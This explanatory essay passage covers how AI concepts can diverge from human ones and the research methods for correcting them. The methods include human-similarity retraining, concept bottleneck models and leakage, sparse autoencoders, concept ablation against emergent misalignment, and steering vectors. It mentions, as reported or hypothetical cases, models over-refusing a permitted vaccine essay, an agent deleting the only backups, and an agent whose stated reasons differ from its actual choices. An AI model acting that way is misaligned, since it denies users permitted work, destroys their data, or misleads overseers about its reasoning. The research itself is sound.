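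Familiar words can hide a mismatch in concepts. Developers, users and models may all accept "minimize harm" but understand it differently, and ordinary cases may never reveal the difference. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Even if a model understands the words correctly, it may not act on them, which was the issue between Barnett and Yudkowsky.

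Rewards and labelled examples alone can hide a concept mismatch just as well as a written specification can, so this problem is not a good reason to go back to them. The CoinRun agent looked successful until researchers moved the coin. A written specification makes such mismatches easier to look for, because researchers can generate cases in which its principles conflict or their meaning is unclear.

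Searching for disagreement among models will miss a misreading they all share, so researchers also need to compare the models' behaviour with the text. In the stress tests, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec at the time required them to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the refusals broke this rule, though the models seem to have been following the Spec's other instructions about factual accuracy.

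The harm a hidden mismatch can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. If an assistant misreads a word, the user can often notice the poor answer and correct it. An agent may have deleted the backups before anyone learns how it understood "free some disk space". OpenAI's principles therefore call for agents to prefer reversible actions and to minimize and disclose irreversible ones. Developers could go further and require explicit permission for anything irreversible. The agent would still need to recognise which actions can't be undone, but that is usually easier than working out what somebody has implicitly agreed to.

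## Can training make a model's concepts more human?

When a rule's meaning depends largely on a model's own concepts, developers can write a more detailed rule or try to change the concepts. In 2015, Kaj Sotala proposed changing them by making similarity to human concepts part of a machine's training. Researchers have since tried something similar with photographs of objects. Others have tested whether human-like representations make values easier to learn, and some have let people teach a robot a concept it lacks.

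### Retraining vision models on human judgments

When people see a fox, a starfish and a cat, most pick the starfish as the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) explains that most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture. The models usually represent two breeds of dog as similar, but they are worse at broad groupings. One image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits.

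Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to correct this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025). They started with the human odd-one-out choices that Du and colleagues had compared with those of language models. These choices cover too few images to retrain a large model on directly. When the researchers tried it, the models overfitted, and almost all became worse at learning a new category from one example.

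They therefore used the human choices to train a teacher that could label new images. The teacher was a large model that had already learned from images and captions. The researchers left it unchanged and added a final step, which converts its internal pattern x for an image into

x′ = Wx + b.

Training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b. A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, so the teacher retains most of the fine distinctions it already makes.

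People don't always agree on the odd one out, so the researchers estimated the probability that people would give each of the three possible answers. Training then brought the teacher's probabilities closer to these by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that de Blanc used. For example, lemons, a telephone booth and a gazelle have no obvious odd one out, so people's answers might split 50%, 30% and 20%. A teacher that gave the most popular answer a probability of 98%, and the others 1% each, would then receive a penalty of about 1.28 for being too certain. Training raised the teacher's agreement with the human choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. Random guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree with each other, the researchers put the highest achievable agreement at 66.7%.

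The teacher then processed 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The researchers grouped the photographs into clusters by similarity, drew 10 million sets of three, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for every set. They then retrained several "student" models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

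For a new test, the researchers collected choices from 473 people. The table shows how often seven students agreed with the majority.

| | Three different categories | All from one category | Two from one category, one from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students before retraining | 35–57% | 41–63% | 70–94% |
| Retrained without the human choices | 49–59% | 55–60% | 88–93% |
| Retrained with the human choices | 66–69% | 59–63% | 93–94% |
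| One person compared with the others' majority | 62% | 66% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |

The human choices helped most with broad groupings, where the retrained students predicted the majority's choice better than a typical person did. The students also became uncertain about the same sets as people. For broad groupings, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

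### Did the retrained models become more reliable?

The retrained models also did better on unfamiliar images. Retraining helped every type of model in one group of tests, where a model might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. Accuracy also rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points on a test using natural photographs that models tend to misclassify but people find easier. When models had to learn from one example per category, retraining improved results in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.

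The human choices account for only part of the improvement in learning from one example. Students still gained much of it when Muttenthaler and colleagues used a teacher that had not learned from those choices, and adding the human data brought a further small gain in 80 of 110 comparisons. The human data had a larger effect on what the models treated as similar. The researchers asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents were in 200 pairs of images on which two versions of one student differed most. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the version trained on human choices and at −0.12 with the version trained without them.

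This method needs millions of human choices at the start, after which the teacher model can label as many images as developers want. But extra labels bring diminishing returns, and the original choices limit what the teacher can pass on. Retraining improved agreement with people about different animals and different cars, but it had no clear advantage for fruit, furniture and vegetables. The researchers suggest that the original dataset contains fewer examples of these. If so, a teacher trained on choices about household objects would be little help in teaching another model the concept of consent.

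The tests included unusual images, but people agree that an oddly posed dog is a dog once they recognise it. A molecular smiley face would be a different kind of test, because the dispute is about what the category should include.

### Do human-like representations make values easier to learn?

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) consider a robot assistant that steals candy and receives a penalty. Its owner wants it to avoid other thefts without trying them first. Whether it does depends on which actions it represents as similar.

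Suppose the robot's only experience is a reward of −10 for stealing candy. Under the kind of learning rule that Wynn and colleagues analyse, it predicts −10 × k for another action, where k is the similarity between the two on a scale from 0 to 1. If it gives stealing money a similarity of 0.8, it expects −8 and avoids it. If it gives a similarity of 0.1, it expects only −1 and may try it. With more experience, the prediction is

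ŷ = K*ᵀK⁻¹y,

where y lists the rewards so far, K contains the similarities among the actions already tried, and K* contains their similarities to the new action.

To test this on human values, the researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. They had 200 people judge how similar the actions were, and another 200 rate them from 0 to 100 for morality or for one of nine other qualities, including fairness and honesty. They then collected similarity judgments from 20 language models. The rank correlations between the models' judgments and the human ones were between 0.06 and 0.40, so the test included no model whose judgments closely matched people's.

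The researchers gave each table to a simple learning agent that could not change it. The agent had 1,000 rounds to learn about 25 of the actions. In each round, it chose from ten of them and received a reward close to the average human rating of its choice. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further learning. The researchers counted any action rated below 50 as bad.

Agents with more human-like tables chose new actions that were more moral on average (a correlation of 0.63) and took fewer bad ones (−0.69). The pattern held for eight of the other nine qualities. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because it depends so much on who is doing the action.

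The results from the learning phase are less clear. More human-like agents earned higher rewards, but for four qualities, including morality and compassion, they also took slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents chose more actions that people rated just below 50 but far fewer rated close to 0. Learning this way is safer if one serious harm matters more than several minor ones, but a total count of bad actions would not show this benefit.

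Models with more human-like tables might also have been better in other ways, so these correlations alone don't show that the similarities caused the improvement. The researchers therefore shifted each model's table gradually towards the human one, and performance improved. They also tried a table based only on each description's length in characters. When learning morality, an agent with this table took 594 bad actions in 1,000 rounds, compared with 38 for an agent with the human table.

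Judging every pair of actions quickly becomes impractical, since 50 actions make 1,225 pairs and 500 make 124,750. A larger system would probably need an artificial teacher like the one for images. The study also didn't test unusual cases, because its new actions came from the same list of mostly everyday actions as the familiar ones. Similarities between familiar and new actions predicted performance better than similarities among familiar actions did, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.50 respectively for morality. This suggests that a model could have a human view of ordinary thefts and still misjudge a new kind of theft if it didn't connect the two.

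### Robots that ask for a missing feature

Similarity judgments are less useful when a machine's description of the world leaves out something people care about, as it would if the maze software had not recorded notches. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) developed a way for a robot to detect such a gap and ask a person to fill it.

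In one household example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and the owner doesn't want the cup to pass over a laptop. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the arm's height above the table and the tilt of the cup, but none of them measures distance from the laptop. When the owner pushes the arm aside, a robot programmed to treat its list of features as complete might infer that the owner wanted the cup lower.

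Instead, the robot compares the actual push, a, with a*, the most efficient push that would have changed its known features in the same way. Its confidence in those features is proportional to

1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²),

where ‖a‖ is the size of the push. A hard sideways push that barely affects height or tilt is an inefficient way to change either, so confidence is low. If it falls below a threshold, the robot asks for a new feature. An earlier paper on the method, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), uses Bayes' rule to estimate this confidence from people's behaviour.

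The owner teaches the feature by starting with the arm directly above the laptop and moving it away to a comfortable distance. The robot assumes that the feature gets weaker at every step. A path with 31 recorded positions, the average in the experiments, therefore provides 465 comparisons between earlier and later positions. A small neural network learns a feature φ from these comparisons, using

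P(φ is higher at s than at s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

The robot then returns to the original push and works out how much weight the new feature should have.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that learns a reward directly from demonstrations, without learning features separately. In three tasks with one missing feature, their method learned a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data they tried. They measured this at 10,000 positions throughout the arm's reach, many far from anything the teacher had shown. Their method still did better when 12 novices taught the features in a simulator, even though the other method learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

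Learning a reward from scratch was harder. When experts taught every feature, the new method did better on rewards that combined two or three features, but the rival method could do about as well on a reward based on one simple feature. When novices taught the features, the new method had no reliable advantage. The novices had a difficult task, because they had to control a three-dimensional arm with a mouse, but the result still shows that the method depends on good teaching.

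About ten paths are enough to teach many simple features, but somebody has to teach each one separately, and has to know what is missing and how to demonstrate it. The researchers told the novices which features to teach, and acknowledge that people might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Consent would be harder still, because there is no obvious path along which it steadily decreases. Although the learned features worked in new positions, a feature for distance from a laptop would not protect a handwritten manuscript.

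*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) considers how a robot should ask about features that the teaching left unclear. It assumes that the robot already has a list of possible features, which may come from a language model given a description of the task. Using a model to generate the list could spare people much of the teaching, but if the model leaves out the manuscript, the robot will not ask about it.

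### Whose similarities does the machine learn?

Training on human judgments can also teach a model human mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments contain flaws and contradictions, and that perfect agreement with them may not be desirable. If most people considered a whale more like a shark than like a cow, the teacher model would label millions of images accordingly. The best evidence against this concern is that the retrained models became more accurate, but people also chose the categories in those accuracy tests. The improvement therefore shows that human similarity judgments help a model apply human categories, but not whether those categories are good.

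Averaging may also hide differences between people, such as disagreement over whether silence counts as consent. The probabilities in the teacher's training preserve some disagreement, but they don't record who disagreed. An even split looks the same whether everybody is torn between two answers or half the people are certain of one and half are certain of the other.

Wynn and colleagues suggest that matching a particular person's representations might help with values that vary a lot between people, such as difficulty, but they leave this to future work. Bobu's robot already learns from the person it works with, so it doesn't need to average across people, but each owner has to teach it.

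Retraining also made the vision models' representations more similar to one another. This could be a disadvantage for developers who look for unclear rules by checking where models disagree, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Model Spec. Models that learned from the same teacher might share its mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they understood a rule correctly.

### Does matching people reduce capability?

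Training directly on the small set of human choices made the vision models less capable, but using the teacher mostly avoided this. Across several variants of ImageNet, the retrained models' accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Among the stronger models, however, the SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renderings. For the newer SigLIP2, the effect on these variants was negligible or harmful.

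The benefit might therefore disappear as models improve, but among three models that differed mainly in size, the largest gained most. Retraining raised its accuracy after ten examples of each category by 8.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the smallest. The base model's size and training both seem to matter.

Training could cause a more serious loss where machines have useful concepts that people lack. If developers trained AlphaZero to group chess positions as grandmasters do, it might lose some of the concepts that Schut and colleagues found in it. The image tests could not detect such a loss, because their correct answers come from human labels.

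Wynn and colleagues accept that non-human representations may be better for some tasks. In their experiment with description length, when the reward depended on length, the human table led to 72 bad choices during learning, compared with 31 for the length-based table. Developers might therefore make only the part of a system that evaluates outcomes more human-like, and let the rest use whatever concepts work best. The evaluating part would then need an accurate translation of what the rest had inferred, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues illustrated with the diamond.

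### Extending the methods to language models

Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have a similar weakness in broad groupings, because training mainly rewards them for distinguishing between likely words. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) adds training on concepts to the usual training on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model predicts. On nine sets of sentence pairs, the resulting models matched human similarity ratings better than the alternatives did, and the match improved as concept training received more weight.

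A model could score well on sentence similarity and still have a poor concept of consent. "She agreed to the operation" and "She submitted to the operation" describe almost the same event, but only the first clearly suggests consent.

Wynn and colleagues also propose using similarity to human representations to choose a model's design and training data. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) makes the kind of comparison this would require, using 35,000 similarity judgments from each of 77 language models.

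There is less evidence that such choices would improve agents' behaviour. When Wynn and colleagues had nine language models choose actions directly from the written descriptions, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run. More human-like models did only slightly better. Human-likeness had a correlation of 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral choices. The task was too easy to distinguish the models well. A harder task could include emergencies that look harmless, such as the cheerful message from the user who has taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, and test whether retraining makes a model treat them more like other emergencies than like harmless messages.

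## Can people inspect a machine's concepts and correct them?

Developers who retrain a model's concepts have to do so before they know which cases will cause trouble. People could instead inspect the concepts a model has applied to a particular case and correct the wrong ones. They would need to know which of the model's internal numbers represents which concept, and a number may not represent the concept people have labeled it with.

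### Answers that depend on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts that people have named, then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea and used it to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. One network, g, turns an X-ray x into scores for ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Another network, f, turns those scores into a grade of severity from 0 to 3:

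ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur can change the spur score, and f recalculates the grade.

The same design could help with the Tylenol message. Suppose an assistant scores each message from 0 to 1 for physical danger, d, and for distress, s. It calculates urgency as 0.8d + 0.2s and recommends emergency treatment when the result is above 0.5. For the cheerful message about 8,000 milligrams, it predicts d = 0.1 and s = 0. Urgency is 0.08, so the assistant helps the user find more pills. A nurse who reviews the scores changes d to 1, which raises urgency to 0.8, and the assistant recommends treatment. The nurse can also see from the scores that the assistant misjudged the danger. If it had predicted d = 0.9 but the formula had given d too little weight, the mistake would have been in the formula.

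Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing the model's scores with the values recorded in the data. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often a person would notice which score was wrong. Without corrections, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary network. On a harder task, identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, the best bottleneck model had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

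Named concepts also made the bird models less dependent on backgrounds. The researchers pasted each species onto its own type of scenery for training, then shuffled the scenery for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species have black wings, so a network learning to recognize black wings sees them against many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any one.

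Koh and colleagues trained some models to minimize the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. When they set λ to only 0.01 for the X-rays, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error in its answers. The second network had learned to use whatever the first one put in the "bone spur" score, which no longer matched bone spurs well.

### What else a score can carry

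Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that the concept's true label does not. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the images included no 4s or 5s, so the correct labels were always "no" and could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. A network given only the two scores still got 69% right, where guessing would give 50%. Each score measures how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5, which gives some information about which digit it is. The researchers had trained the concept scores before introducing the odd-even task, so leakage can occur even when nothing in training rewards it.

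Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was "yes" if at least two were present. Someone who knows only two of the concepts has to guess whenever exactly one of them is present, which happens in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases. If they compare a random "yes" case with a random "no" case, they will be unable to tell which is which a quarter of the time. They will therefore rank the pair correctly with a probability of

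3/4 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 0.875.

A bottleneck model with scores for only those two concepts reached 0.999. Training had encoded information about the missing concept in the two scores.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this kind of leakage using mutual information, the measure in Wentworth's telephone theorem. A score ĉ leaks information about the answer Y when it reveals more about Y than the true label c does:

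I(ĉ; Y) > I(c; Y).

One example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the model's concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in its score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every score to "yes" or "no" before the second network receives it. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model with rounded scores cannot leak if its two networks are trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, having found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about simple images.

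Developers can test for leakage by giving each training image the concept labels of another image and retraining the model, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance. In the paper's tests, its new model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier type of model that needs no hand-labelled concepts leaked strongly.

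Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against eliminating leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will therefore be inaccurate. A strict bottleneck model limited to 22 bird attributes identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model that also used 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73.3%, and it predicted the named attributes almost as accurately as the strict model did. It also remained correctable, because training had penalized wrong answers given after all the named attributes were set to their true values.

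This argument is good for identifying birds, where people can check the answer, but less reassuring for values. Any list of concepts for well-being will be incomplete, and a nurse could correct the danger score without learning what the 500 unlabelled numbers contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with the same list also gives only partial explanations, and is less accurate. But the strict model has the advantage that people know what it leaves out.

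A newer design uses a written caption as the bottleneck, so people can correct it by editing the text. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the researchers chose each concept from a list for the correct class, so the added concepts partly revealed the correct answer. Edits by a person who didn't know the class might help less.

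### Finding concepts that nobody named

Most models have no bottleneck, so researchers must look for concepts in their internal states. To build a probe, they record the model's state x for each of a set of labelled examples, then fit a direction w and a number b so that w·x + b is positive when the concept is present. Koh and colleagues found that probes on an ordinary network got 9% of bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. They add that an accurate probe shows only that the state contains the information. The model might not use it, and changing the state along w might change other concepts too.

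A sparse autoencoder, the tool that OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona" feature, needs no labels. It converts the state x into a long list of features s and then tries to rebuild x from them:

s = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = sD.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each row of D is the direction for one feature. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |sⱼ|,

where the second term keeps most features at zero for any given input. People then name each feature after reading the inputs that activate it most. The name is a guess from examples, with the same weakness as a machine's guess from labelled smiles, and a feature may also respond to several unrelated things.

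In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) use these unnamed features to look for gaps in a list of named concepts. They imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to rise as the other falls. But on a round Earth, someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles. A change in depth, which the traveller has no concept of, breaks the expected relation between the two known concepts.

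To measure this, let Z be the similarity between the directions of two named concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an unnamed feature. All three lie between −1 and 1. The concepts are frustrated when

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁S₂),

and the strength of the frustration is |S₁S₂|. For each pair of named concepts, the researchers take the feature that produces the strongest frustration, and they average the results over all pairs.

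Suppose that "pleased" and "healthy" have a similarity of 0.5 in an assistant, because healthy people are usually pleased. An unnamed feature has a similarity of 0.6 to "pleased" and −0.7 to "healthy". The product of these two similarities is −0.42, so the feature contradicts the expected relation with a strength of 0.42. Developers might inspect the feature and find that it represents large doses of a pleasant drug, a case that their ratings of pleased users had missed.

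Ordinary angles between directions did not reliably detect frustration. Parisini and colleagues therefore gave more weight to directions that affect a separate classifier's answers, especially where its predictions are uncertain. By this measure, frustration averaged 0.198 in simulations of a round Earth and 0.126 in simulations of a flat one.

They also generated 600 artificial datasets in which they controlled how hidden concepts related to the named ones.

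| Relation of hidden concepts to named ones | Accuracy of bottleneck model | Accuracy of ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Related, consistent with expectations | 71.8% | 93.6% |
| Related, contradicting expectations | 69.9% | 93.6% |

Contradiction accounted for only about two points of the loss. Most of the loss appeared whenever hidden concepts were related to the named ones, even if the relations were consistent. This is odd, because the paper's formula for the best possible classifier implies that such relations should usually help, by letting the named concepts carry some of the missing information. The loss may therefore come more from the difficulty of training these models than from contradictions between concepts.

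The tests on real data used headlines and birds. In sarcasm detection, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but emotional intensity occurs with both. Adding intensity to the named concepts reduced frustration between the other two (p = 0.0488), and a test that distinguished gulls from terns gave the same p-value. Accuracy rose from 73% to 81% for headlines and from 64% to 76% for birds, but neither gain was statistically significant. The p-values come from ten overlapping divisions of the same data, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers also chose sets of concepts they knew to be frustrated. They have not yet shown that the measure can lead people to a concept they didn't already have, or that the feature behind the frustration in the headlines represents intensity.

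### Removing a concept during training

If people can identify an unwanted concept, they may be able to stop a model from relying on it as it learns. Casademunt and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. Researchers look for directions that represent the unwanted concept, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and someone reads examples to decide which ones to remove. Throughout fine-tuning, they subtract the part of the model's state that lies along each direction. For a single direction v of length 1, the state becomes

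x′ = x − (x·v)v.

During training, the researchers subtract the state's reading along "ill intent", so a reading of 5 becomes 0. The model can no longer fit examples of insecure code by strengthening that concept, so it has to learn them in some other way. The researchers stop subtracting after training.

According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. But the method required a separate sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to interpret the features, and nobody had tested it across a wide range of models.

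Later comparisons were less favourable to concept ablation. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, trained models on examples with both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one case, the answers gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They used two traits because even a method that limits generalisation indiscriminately will look good if the wanted lesson is narrow. Averaged over nine such tests, concept ablation offered a worse trade-off between the traits than the best methods.

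The best methods in that study supply the unwanted trait during training instead of removing it. The researchers first train a small add-on that makes the model behave badly. They attach it while the model learns the new task, then discard the add-on. Its presence reduces the pressure on the model to learn the bad behaviour itself. These methods don't require anyone to specify a direction, but somebody still has to choose examples of the unwanted trait. The results varied so much between tests that the size of the advantage is uncertain.

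*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tried concept ablation on a different problem. Training on a narrow subject leaves a bias in a model's internal states that reveals what the subject was. Ablation reduced this bias modestly, but a substantial amount remained in every model.

Removing one concept can also damage others. *PaCE* (2024) points out that concept directions are often not at right angles. If a state lies along one concept's direction, removing another direction that has a cosine similarity of r with it lowers the state's reading on the first concept by a fraction r². The loss is about 7% at a similarity of 0.26, the average that Reblitz-Richardson found among six moral concepts, and 64% at a similarity of 0.8. Developers who removed "obedience" to make an assistant more independent might also weaken its concept of permission.

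### When steering is unreliable

In Anthropic's study of emotions, steering (adding a direction to the model's state) changed the model's preferences much as the labels would suggest. Other concepts have been harder to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using questions with two possible answers. For each behaviour, the direction was the average difference between the model's states for answers that showed the behaviour, a⁺, and answers that did not, a⁻:

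v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For example, differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to either of them. The average still has a label, such as "honesty", but it describes neither example well. Steering also worked better when the two kinds of answer were clearly separated along the direction. The study concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

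The study also found that seven ways of wording the training prompts produced noticeably different directions for the same behaviour. These directions steered the model about equally well on average, so even when steering works, the direction may not be the model's only representation of that concept. Llama 2 is an old model, and the study tested only one way of finding directions, but developers can run both checks on a newer model before they trust a label.

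Researchers who check only whether the target behaviour changed can miss damage elsewhere. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tested several methods for finding a direction related to coordinating with other AI systems. With one method, Llama 2 7B Chat's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.66 to 0.49, while with another it didn't change. The first method barely affected Qwen2.5 7B, whose score went from 0.68 to 0.67. Directions with the same label can therefore have very different side effects, depending on how researchers found them and which model they use them in.

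### Repair through conversation

Most users can't inspect a model's internal states, but they can ask how it interprets a word. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, propose a structure for such conversations. In their main example, someone asks an AI system to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text. If the person answers that the poster is "too childish", the system may change the colours without resolving the difference over what appeals to a five-year-old.

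In this framework, a frame is one party's understanding of the task. It contains the attributes that matter, their preferred values, how they depend on one another, what is forbidden, and which considerations take priority. Two frames can differ in any of these, so the parties try to find the difference, change one or both frames, and check the result. They can stop once the remaining differences no longer matter for the task, so they don't need identical concepts.

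The agent that has to free some disk space could state, before deleting anything, that it is choosing files by size and age. The user would notice that it has left out whether another copy exists. The user could add this to the frame directly and give it priority over size. They could also supply a fact, such as that the old backups are the only copies, or ask the agent to imagine that the laptop fails tomorrow. The framework includes all three kinds of correction because people often know that something is wrong before they can say what it is.

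At present, correcting a misunderstanding falls mostly to users, who have to notice it, guess its cause, word a correction and check whether it worked. Subramonyam and colleagues want the system to take over part of this work by displaying its frame, suggesting likely corrections and asking the user about a word when the evidence for its meaning conflicts. Users would still decide which interpretation they want. This could help with words like "appropriate" or "important", whose meaning depends too much on the situation for developers to settle in advance.

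The evidence for the framework is thin. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it from research on human cognition and more than 200 hours of discussion, then applied it to problems reported with three existing systems. One was a quiz generator that had trouble identifying which parts of a textbook to focus on. They suggest it could list its criteria for choosing material, so a teacher could remove word frequency and give more weight to causes. They did not build this feature or test it with users, and they acknowledge that a conceptual mismatch may not have caused the original problem.

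They also do not claim that a displayed frame shows what is happening inside the model. The agent might list "no other copy exists" as a reason to keep a file and still choose which files to delete by size. This is a version of the problem that Christiano and colleagues studied with the diamond. Users can partly check for it by changing the frame and watching what the agent does. They could first give it a folder of disposable files, including some large ones with no other copy. If the agent deletes those, it is not using the displayed frame.
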